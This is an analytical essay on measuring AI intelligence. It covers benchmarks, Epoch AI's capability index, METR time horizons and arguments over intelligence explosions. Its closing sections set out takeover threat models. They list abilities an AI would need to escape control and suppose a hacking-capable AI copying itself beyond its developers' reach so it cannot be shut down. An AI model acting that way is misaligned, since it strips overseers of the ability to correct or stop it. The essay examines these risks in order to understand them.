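### Easy tasks that models still fail

Even a perfect general factor would not show that models have the same mix of abilities as people. The invented scores below illustrate this.

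| | Mathematics | Counting objects in a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50 | 20 |
| Model 2 | 70 | 30 |
| Model 3 | 90 | 40 |
| Typical person | 40 | 95 |

The models' scores are perfectly correlated across tests, so a single component captures all the differences between them. Yet Model 3 is far better than the person at mathematics and far worse at counting. The factor analyses compare models only with each other, so they cannot show how people compare with the models. Alexander can therefore be right that abilities rise together while his critics are also right that AI is very uneven by human standards.

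In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for this unevenness directly, using a benchmark of 544 text and picture questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants. The researchers kept an original only if people would find it simple, a wrong answer would look absurd, and at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

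The researchers then tested 18 models. The five best got between 96% and 98% of the questions right on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4%. Some smaller models did much worse, and the lowest consistency score among the models the researchers plotted was below 19%.

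Part of this fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. People also sometimes miscount. Because the researchers chose questions that some model had failed, the results don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

The five best models gave at least one right answer when they had several tries at each family. They evidently had the ability but didn't always use it. This inconsistency matters most in work where one mistake has serious consequences.

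Visual perception also accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses on another 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, in areas such as reading text in images and tracking objects. These weaknesses are easy to miss in the factor analyses, because a general factor can summarise only the abilities that researchers test. Zhu, for example, left the leaderboard's only benchmark with pictures out of the main analysis because too few models had a score on it.

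Weak vision would be a serious handicap for a robot, but much less of one for an AI that works through text and code.

Some gaps of this kind have closed. People with no special training used to beat every model on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable later scored 81.9%. The benchmark's website has since crossed out the claim that people outperform every model tested.

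### Two readings of the same results

Researchers who agree on all these numbers can still disagree about what the numbers mean. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces many such disagreements to two views of intelligence, which researchers often hold without stating them. Intelligence realists think that intelligence is one universal capacity, and that all systems can be ranked by how much of it they have. Intelligence pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of agent and environment, with no common standard for comparing them.

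Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence is a clear example of realism:

Υ(π) = Σ *w*_μ *V*_μ(π)

Here *V*_μ(π) measures how well an agent π achieves its goals in an environment μ, and *w*_μ is the weight of that environment. The agent's intelligence, Υ, is the weighted sum of its results in every environment. The formula depends on the assumption that results in different environments can be added together, which pluralists deny.

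Realists and pluralists disagree even about how to describe a desert ant finding its way home. The ant keeps track of the distances and directions it has travelled, which works well in a featureless desert but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A realist sees ants and people as solving the same problem, finding a path, by different methods. A pluralist replies that only a human observer would describe the ant as solving that problem.

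Realists take the steady improvement of larger models on many tasks as a sign that AI is approaching general intelligence. In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft argued that GPT-4's performance across so many fields made it an early and incomplete version of a general intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Oldenburg and colleagues give as an example of a pluralist, had warned in 2021 against treating success at narrow tasks as a first step towards general intelligence. She quoted the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who likened such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. On the pluralist view, rising scores may show only that developers have become good at raising them.

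The two sides also disagree about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Realists may see a real jump in reasoning, whereas pluralists suspect that the way researchers mark the test creates the apparent jump. If a test requires a ten-digit answer and gives no credit for partly correct ones, a model that gets each digit right half the time will almost never succeed. At 80% per digit it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 98% it succeeds 82% of the time. Gradual improvement on each digit can therefore look like a sudden new ability in the test scores. Some jumps may be illusory for this reason, but a model that can do long calculations correctly is still more useful, and possibly more dangerous, than one that can't.

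A realist would expect better engineering to fix the failures in Humanity's First Exam, while a pluralist would see them as signs that models process pictures in a fundamentally different way from people. The results on SimpleBench favour the realist's prediction but don't establish the theory behind it, because developers may have closed the gap on that test by training models on similar questions.

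If pluralists count every way of thinking that suits its environment as intelligent, then every species that has survived is intelligent, and calling a species intelligent explains very little. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that pluralists would do better to ask about other properties, such as how dangerous one agent is to another, which is close to what people worried about control want to know.

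Epoch AI proposes a test that could help separate the deep and contingent explanations. Researchers would find a task unlike anything in the models' training and check whether the models' general scores predicted how well they did on it. A strong correlation would suggest that training in familiar skills also improves unfamiliar ones. But people outside the AI companies don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unfamiliar.

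## Whether intelligence can be measured well enough to extrapolate

A general factor can rank AI models from weakest to strongest. But claims that progress is speeding up, and forecasts of the year in which models will surpass people, also depend on how far apart the models are. Brock's objection to Altman's and Aschenbrenner's forecasts was about these distances.

### Rankings, intervals and a true zero

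The finishing order of a race ranks the runners but doesn't show how far apart they were. On an interval scale such as Celsius, equal steps are equal amounts, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change as going from 20 to 30. A ratio scale also has a true zero, where there is none of the quantity, and "twice as much" makes sense only on such a scale. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C, because in kelvins, which start from absolute zero, the temperatures are about 293 and 283, a difference of 3.5%.

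Suppose a company releases one AI system a year, and each is better than the last. All three sets of scores below fit that ranking.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5, if the pattern continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Scale B | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Scale C | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 1.94 |

Progress is steady on scale A, exponential on scale B and nearly over on scale C. A ranking alone gives no reason to prefer one scale to another, so it can't support a growth curve or a claim that growth is slowing.

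Relabelling the scale doesn't change the predicted date for reaching a given level. Suppose a typical person would score 60 on scale A. That person would score 64 on scale B and 1.97 on scale C, and all three patterns reach the person's score in year 6. A forecaster can therefore use any scale that includes people and on which past progress has been regular, provided there is reason to expect the regularity to last.

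### How temperature became a quantity

The first instruments for comparing temperatures, in the early 1600s, could rank two rooms by warmth but couldn't show how much warmer one was. Later thermometers had numbers, but those filled with different liquids gave different readings. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes the problem. If an alcohol thermometer and a mercury thermometer both read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, with even divisions in between, the alcohol thermometer will read about 44 when the mercury one reads 50. Nobody could tell which liquid expanded evenly as it warmed without already having a correct thermometer.

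In the 1840s the physicist Victor Regnault found that thermometers filled with gas agreed with each other best. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then found a definition that didn't depend on any particular substance. A perfect heat engine takes in heat *Q*₁ at a high temperature *T*₁ and gives out heat *Q*₂ at a low temperature *T*₂, and Kelvin's scale makes the two ratios equal:

*T*₁/*T*₂ = *Q*₁/*Q*₂

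This gave temperature equal intervals and a true zero, and it tied both to a law of physics.

The psychologist Joel Michell argues that psychologists took up the practical task of building instruments to measure mental attributes without first doing the scientific task of finding out whether those attributes are quantities. He says they took that for granted. People can show that length is a quantity by laying two rods end to end, but nobody can do that with two minds. In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey published an indirect test, which examines how two factors, such as a person's ability and a question's difficulty, trade off against each other. Michell complains that psychologists have seldom used it.

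IQ is an example of what Michell means. Testers rank people by their results and then fit the ranking to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The step from 100 to 115 equals the step from 115 to 130 because the testers defined the scale that way. Michell's criticism leaves open whether intelligence is a quantity. Physicists in 1700 faced much the same question about temperature, and they took another century and a half to settle it.

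### Epoch AI's capability index

Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, or even months, so no single one can track AI for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this problem by joining many benchmarks together. They used 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and assumed that each result follows one equation:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*_b(*C*_m − *D*_b))

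Here *C*_m is the capability of model *m*, *D*_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α*_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If *α*_b is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 95% when it is three units above.

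A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the results. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests they took. Chess ratings similarly use shared opponents to compare players who have never played each other.

The equation has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change its predictions, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the zero and the unit using one benchmark, a test of common sense called WinoGrande. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, but this doesn't make GPT-5 66% more capable. Epoch AI's public index uses a different zero and unit, and gives GPT-5 a score of 150.

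The intervals depend on the shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and the line fitted the data equally well. Suppose four successive models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on a benchmark. The S-curve places them equal steps apart, but with the straight line the steps shrink from 23 points to 15 and then 7, so progress seems to be slowing. The scores alone can't show which reading is right.

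The index still gives forecasters one thing they need, a scale on which past progress has been regular. The capability of the leading models has risen in nearly a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year, although the equation behind the index contains no dates. When the researchers dropped benchmarks at random and repeated the analysis, they nearly always got a rate between 0.43 and 0.64. However, nobody has shown that the index's units are equal amounts of intelligence.

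### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a measure with a natural unit, time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a set success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI takes, which is usually several times shorter.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt over a hundred tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In symbols, the curve is:

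P(success) = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. This is the same S-curve as in Epoch AI's index, with log *h* in place of capability and log *t* in place of difficulty. But METR bases difficulty on how long the tasks take humans, whereas Epoch AI has to infer it from the models' scores.

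GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it didn't have a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the length of tasks the leading models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

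#### How much depends on the tasks

These figures depend on which tasks METR chooses. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. By May that set had also become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. In November it published new results with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure".

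The human times are also uncertain, because few people attempt each task and some of them fail. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. A plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. On a trend that doubles every 3.6 months, an error of 2.3 times moves a predicted date by only about four months. The doubling time would be wrong, however, if METR happened to hire stronger professionals for the harder tasks, because those tasks would look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

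METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, such as self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks also come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new freelancer could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

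Measuring task length in minutes, which is a ratio scale, doesn't make the horizon a ratio scale for ability. If ability were proportional to the horizon, every doubling would add as much ability as the whole earlier history of AI. At the present pace, that would happen every 3.6 months, even in periods with only routine updates. Someone who knows the multiplication tables can answer in a second a question that takes a young child minutes, but few people would call them a hundred times more intelligent. If the time people need rises exponentially with task difficulty, exponential growth in the horizon could reflect steady growth in ability.

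### One trend with two shapes

Ho and colleagues found that a simple formula converts their index into METR's measure fairly accurately:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 *C* − 4.58)

Each extra unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40, so a steady rise of 0.55 units a year multiplies it by about 7.6 every year. The same progress is therefore a straight line on Epoch AI's chart and an exponential curve on METR's, as it was on scales A and B. Someone who finds the first chart reassuring and the second alarming is reacting largely to the choice of axis.

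The formula also allows a rough test of straight-line extrapolation. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a score of 2.65. At 0.55 units a year, the leading model would have reached about 3.34 by November 2026, which the formula converts into 38 hours. METR's new figure of about a working week is very close. The agreement is partly luck, because METR changed its tasks in the meantime, but a straight line drawn in 2025 would have given a good forecast.

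Claims that progress has accelerated are less secure. Ho and colleagues found that the rate on their index nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time. The change also came when researchers were introducing many new benchmarks in mathematics and reasoning, where the newest models were improving most.

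The result can also depend heavily on where the analyst divides the data. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Anthropic's own version of the index, on which the company's Mythos Preview model scored far above the trend in April 2026. Progress sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the faster period begins with Claude Opus 4.5, but by 4.28 if it begins one model later, with Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the jump at about eight points in two months, a gain that would previously have taken about six months.

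METR then examined the question from inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation. The comparison also assumes that a unit on the index means the same now as it did in 2024.

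### How forecasts have turned out

Ho and colleagues tested their method on past data. A straight line drawn through the index at the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the next year, probably because companies then adopted models that reason at length before answering. They deliberately chose the least favourable date. Progress has also exceeded some bolder expectations. By Mowshowitz's reckoning, the speed-up at Anthropic is several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that METR's findings showed him AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised, and was improving faster.

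Forecasters who expected fast progress have also been wrong. Early in 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt saw fairly good reasons to expect a horizon of eight hours by that August, but the actual figure was a little over two. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt calculated that the horizon had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. At the 2025 pace, the eight-hour forecast was about eight months too early.

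The straight-line forecast was too low because a new method arrived, and the eight-hour forecast was too high because larger training runs did not bring the sudden jump it had allowed for. Either kind of surprise could happen again. Extending the line on the index to October 2028 gives a score of about 4.4. The gain over GPT-5 would be twice as large as GPT-5's gain over GPT-4o. Ho and colleagues warn that this score could be too high if growth in computing power slows, or too low if AI speeds up its own research.

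These forecasts were about things people can count, such as correct answers or hours. Pinker, by contrast, told Aaronson in 2022 that the question of whether larger models would lead to artificial general intelligence was probably badly posed, because he thought "general intelligence" had no clear meaning. Higher test scores since then can't refute that, since he hadn't predicted any score. But they do make his objection less reassuring, because models went on to master many of the tasks people had worried about without anyone first agreeing on what general intelligence is.

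### Where growth might level off

Many quantities grow exponentially for a while and then flatten into an S-shaped curve. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In a well-known model published in 1960, population became infinite in 2026. The actual population is now a little over eight billion, and its growth has slowed greatly.

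Alexander told Pinker that AI need not level off at the human level, and we can indeed learn very little about an S-curve's ceiling from its early part. For example, two time horizons could both start at one hour and at first double every year, even if one will level off at 1,000 hours and the other at a million.

| | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 1,000,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 years | 31 hours | 32 hours |
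| After 10 years | 506 hours | 1,023 hours |
| After 20 years | 999 hours | about 512,000 hours |

After five years, the exponential and the S-curve differ by only 3%, far less than the error in METR's measurements. This is why METR declines to fit an S-curve to its own data. It has seen no sign of slowing, so tiny changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

This supports Alexander against anyone who expects AI to stop just below human ability. It also counts against extending the exponential trend for decades, because a trend that is about to flatten looks the same as one that will continue.

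### Whether ideas get harder to find

The case for an eventual slowdown therefore has to come from the causes of progress. Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines could have general intelligence and approach the human level, and questions only how fast their intelligence could grow from there. In Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.

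His main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. Researchers find the easy ones first, and each later one takes more work. In the 1950s drug companies produced more than forty approved drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but between 1971 and 2014 the research needed for each doubling grew eighteenfold.

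Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, uses the same chip figures and adds the example of physics, where great discoveries came quickly in the 1920s but more slowly afterwards, despite better instruments. The physicist Paul Dirac recalled in 1975 that it had then been easy for "any second-rate physicist to do first-rate work". Mukunda also argues that AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, programming and weather forecasting because they offer plenty of data and quick, clear feedback, and that people apply intelligence to such problems first, leaving those where it is less useful.

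But chips kept improving for all those years, because companies kept hiring more researchers. Falling returns slow progress only if research effort grows more slowly than the difficulty, and AI could increase the effort enormously. Suppose each improvement in AI takes twice as much work as the last. If each new model triples the research done per month, successive improvements might take 12 months, then 8, then about 5. If each new model increases monthly research by only half, they might take 12 months, then 16, then about 21.

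Davidson examines this loop in three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's findings persuaded him that the first stage is much stronger than he had thought, but changed his view of the second only a little. Progress has roughly doubled in speed without a shortage of chips for experiments, which rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still slow progress later. Mowshowitz reports that METR has found no strong diminishing returns so far. Thorstad's argument concerns growth through many orders of magnitude, so one doubling in speed is only a limited test of it.

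#### A thousand times more of what?

Thorstad's other main argument is about measurement. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. Thorstad infers that exponential growth in intelligence would need even faster growth in computing power, and challenges anyone who disagrees to name a measure that rises exponentially.

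METR's time horizon now meets that challenge, at least as Thorstad worded it. But this settles little, because the same progress can be linear on one measure and exponential on another. In the chess example, every extra 400 points on the Elo rating scale multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a program that gains 400 points every few years makes linear progress in rating and exponential progress in its odds. Thorstad's point still holds for computing power, since each equal step in rating has required several times more of it than the one before.

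This difficulty is a bigger problem for the philosopher David Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion. He supposes that a 10% increase in intelligence leads to an increase of at least 10% in the ability to design intelligent machines. Percentages require a true zero, which no measure of intelligence has. Thorstad adds that Chalmers's evidence is a single case, the large difference between what Alan Turing designed and what an average person could have designed. That case comes from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet found the easy ideas.

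#### Computing power and better methods

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of AI's progress comes from bigger training runs and how much from better methods. They assumed that capability follows:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *F* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, *k* is the return on extra computing power, and *b* is the quality of the methods. The central estimate is that *b* rises by 0.3 units a year, more than half of the total rise of 0.55. This means the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The estimate is very uncertain, and results for different families of models range from almost no change to a fiftyfold fall.

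Other estimation methods gave equally scattered results. When Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less computing power, the median reduction was about tenfold a year, but the figures ranged from twofold to 400-fold. A standard regression gave about twentyfold, but companies were improving their methods and increasing their computing power at the same time, so the regression can't cleanly separate the two effects.

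If better methods matter as much as the central estimate suggests, forecasts based only on resources leave out what may be the larger source of recent progress. This applies both to Altman's formula, in which intelligence equals the logarithm of resources, and to predictions that AI will stall when companies can't build data centres fast enough. The supply of chips and electricity is fairly easy to project, but nobody has a good theory of when researchers will run out of better algorithms.

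### Forecasting a task and forecasting intelligence

Newport rejects extrapolation altogether. He writes that superintelligence, if possible, is "many, many key technical innovations away" and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough to reach it. He also writes that AI companies avoid the problem by assuming their models will work out the missing steps themselves. A reader replied that early in 2026 the best models had scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar puzzles, and that by September they had completely solved it.

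The reply is strong evidence about puzzles of that kind, but Newport's claim was about superintelligence, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure. No test result could show that his claim was wrong, because he names neither the missing innovations nor a task that language models will still fail at in two years.

A forecast about a task avoids both problems. "By the end of 2027, an AI will complete half of a stated set of month-long programming tasks" has a date and a pass mark, and it requires no opinion about what intelligence is. METR's current trend supports this forecast. A working month is a little over four working weeks, so two doublings from one-week tasks, which would take about seven months, would nearly reach month-long tasks.

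Such a forecast is harder to justify for other kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November tests included tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check each answer, as it can in programming and much of mathematics. That method works less well when success is hard to define or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction.

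Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap at Epoch AI. Those two models have the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, but when Hong gave them and four others real tasks from the organisation's work, none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A trend in the index would not have revealed this, and it can't be used to predict when the gap will close. To predict that, researchers would have to give each new generation of models the same kinds of tasks and plot the results separately.

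## Whether safety researchers' concerns depend on a single scale

Forecasting when AI will complete month-long programming tasks doesn't require a theory of intelligence, and many safety researchers say much the same about their fear of losing control of AI. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss the objection in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that intelligence isn't a scalar, which is a quantity that a single number can express. They also accept that extra computing power won't always make an AI smarter, and that a smarter AI won't always be more powerful. But they argue that human intelligence has many limitations too, and people still reached the moon. Animal intelligence isn't a scalar either, yet people are far ahead of chimpanzees. They think an equally decisive gap could open between AI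 and people.

### What the critics attack

Yudkowsky and Soares cite Davis as one source of the objection. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the draft of a review of Bostrom's book, Davis (2014) accused Bostrom of assuming that intelligence is a one-dimensional quantity with almost no upper limit, that a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power, and that enough intelligence makes a machine virtually omnipotent.

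A few months later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied that Bostrom had claimed none of this. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out that Bostrom calls the single dimension inessential and the growth equations "intended for illustration only". Bostrom also makes the critics' point himself. He writes that if someone could prove that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, because it might be a bundle of tricks for solving IQ questions.

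Still, the critics are right that some accounts of superintelligence use a single scale. In passages that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, Bostrom describes an AI that rises to a "human baseline", then matches the combined intellect of all humanity, then goes far beyond it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. This definition compares two distances, so a ranking of minds isn't enough to support it. As Davis argued, the prediction of a quick jump past human level also depends on treating intelligence as one quantity.

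MIRI defends the loose use of "intelligence" with a story about a Sumerian merchant 5,000 years ago. The merchant sees that writing lets people keep good ideas and combine them, and concludes that "society's knowledge level" will rise faster and faster. No such quantity exists, but the merchant's prediction is better than the common view of the time that knowledge only decays. Still, nobody could have used it to predict when the printing press would arrive. Safety researchers who use "intelligence" this loosely can likewise defend a claim about the direction of progress, but not about its timing.

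### Machines larger than people

The best-known answer to the objection is *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a parody co-written by the physicist Max Tegmark. It gives seven arguments that no machine will ever be larger than a person. One is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning. It could mean matching an average person's height, volume or weight, but people differ in all of these, and there are infinitely many other ways to measure size. According to this argument, any future machine will therefore be larger than people by some measures and smaller by others, as lamp posts are today.

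People have no agreed measure of largeness, but a cargo ship is larger than a person by every reasonable measure. The parody therefore refutes Kelly's argument that "smarter than humans" must be meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions.

The parody doesn't show that an AI better than people at everything is possible, let alone likely. Cargo ships already exist, but no such AI does. Size is also an easy case, because geometry makes its measures rise together. If a shipbuilder doubles a hull's length, width and height, its volume grows eightfold. No such law connects skill at mathematics with skill at persuasion. Size has units, so an engineer can say how much larger next year's ship will be. The parody doesn't count against Chilson and Schwitzgebel's more careful view that AI will probably remain worse than people at some things.

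### Ranking by a list of abilities

In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell agrees that nobody can rank all humans in strict order of intelligence, since one person may have better spatial abilities and another better social ones. He also calls it meaningless to compare the intelligence of AlphaGo with that of Google's search engine. But he argues that a machine could exceed people in all the relevant dimensions, and then nobody would need to combine them into a single score.

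This amounts to a rule for ranking. One system outranks another if it is at least as good at every relevant ability and better at one or more. The rule needs no unit and no weights, only a way to tell which system is better at each ability. In return, it leaves many pairs unranked. Suppose *k* abilities are unrelated, and two people chosen at random never tie. The chance that one of them beats the other at everything is:

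2 × (1/2)^*k*

If abilities are independent, the chance that one of two minds is better than the other at all of them is 50% for two abilities, 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. The chance is higher if the abilities are correlated, but a long enough list will still leave most pairs unranked.

Much therefore depends on which abilities count as relevant. The newsletter post *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* (2025) suggests that AI will have reached human level when nobody can find anything it does worse than people, but concedes that an adult human isn't smarter than a chimpanzee in every way. A commenter on *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI* gives the example that a chimpanzee would be better at planning a route through the treetops and knowing which branches to avoid. The newsletter post argues that such advantages stopped mattering once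 people could irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and that chimpanzees now survive because people let them.

The abilities relevant to control are those that help determine who is in charge. MIRI lists five from Bostrom's book: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. MIRI adds that Bostrom expects a self-improving AI to learn electrical engineering before impressionist painting, because engineering helps it obtain resources for almost any goal.

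The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped with the newsletter post, thinks the weaknesses will matter more than this suggests. He expects even very skilled AI to keep making mistakes that look foolish to people and harm the AI itself. It may learn to avoid situations where it does badly, just as people turn on the light when they enter a dark room. But a system that attempts something big enough will run into tasks it is bad at. Easwaran concludes that the danger remains and will probably look "weirder" than in most accounts, where the AI solves every problem smoothly. His argument is a good reason to doubt detailed stories of a flawless takeover, though an AI that blunders could still be impossible to switch off.

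### Whether the gap would be decisive

The comparison with chimpanzees shows that one species can dominate another without being better at everything, but not that every large mental advantage leads to dominance. Davis noted that brains had grown a great deal before humans appeared, without any spectacular gain in power. He suggested that a superintelligence might have no more power over people than an elephant has over a mouse.

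MIRI replies that AI could have advantages no animal has had, such as speed. Signals in a computer can travel more than a million times faster than signals in nerves. At a million times human speed, a group of AI scientists could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. Speed has a unit and a true zero, so this argument doesn't need a scale of intelligence.

Davis had already objected that running faster only saves time, since a slower machine could do the same things if people were willing to wait. But in a struggle over control, the side that needs more time may lose. MIRI concedes that thinking speed would matter less if a discovery first required a huge particle accelerator, which would also make the AI easier to monitor.

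### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers tried to restate the argument for an intelligence explosion without mentioning intelligence. The restated argument needs two abilities:

- *G*, which feeds on itself: a system with more of *G* can build systems with proportionately more of it still
- *H*, an ability people care about, which rises whenever *G* rises far enough.

*G* might be programming and *H* some kind of scientific reasoning. If people can build a system that is better at programming than they are, it can build a better one, and so on. Suppose each generation has 10% more of *G* than the last. After *n* generations, *G* has grown by a factor of 1.1^*n*, so it is 100 times greater after 49 generations. *H* can also become 100 times greater, even if it lags far behind *G*. If *H* rises a hundredfold only when *G* rises a thousandfold, that takes 73 generations.

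Chalmers admits that the link between the two abilities is an open question. People care whether AI will become much better at science, at making weapons or at making peace, but it might get better at programming without getting better at any one of these. He calls this a "correlation obstacle". But he adds that the link only has to hold for some type of system that people or machines can build. *G* could also help indirectly, because an AI that writes superb software but can't persuade anyone might still write a second AI that can.

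This version answers the complaint that intelligence is not one thing, but it still relies on percentages, which require a scale with a true zero. Chalmers concedes that an argument of this kind can succeed on one measure and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. The gains could also shrink. If they were 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, halving each time, *G* would grow by no more than about 21% in total. A forecast of an explosion therefore needs evidence about real gains in programming from one generation of AI to the next.

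### Five abilities with an 80% chance each

Correlation affects both how likely people are to lose control and how fast that might happen. The table shows the chance that AI will have the abilities it needs by a certain date if each of the five abilities on MIRI's list has an 80% chance of passing the human level by then. The 80% figure is only an illustration.

| Abilities an AI needs to escape control | If the abilities are independent | If they always rise together |
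|---|---|---|
| All five | 33% | 80% |
| At least four | 74% | 80% |
| At least three | 94% | 80% |
| Any one | over 99.9% | 80% |

If the abilities are independent, the chance of having all five is 0.8⁵, and the chance of having at least one is 1 − 0.2⁵. If they always rise together, an AI has either all of them or none, so every row is the same. Benchmark scores suggest that the abilities are partly correlated.

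Uneven progress is therefore reassuring only if a danger requires every ability, and it is alarming if one ability is enough. An AI that attacked humanity, kept its plans secret and then ran its own factories would probably need all five abilities. An AI that is superhuman only at hacking might copy itself to computers its developers can't reach. They could not then shut it down, even if it were unable to run a factory or win an argument. People might also hand over most business decisions to an AI that is good only at economic work.

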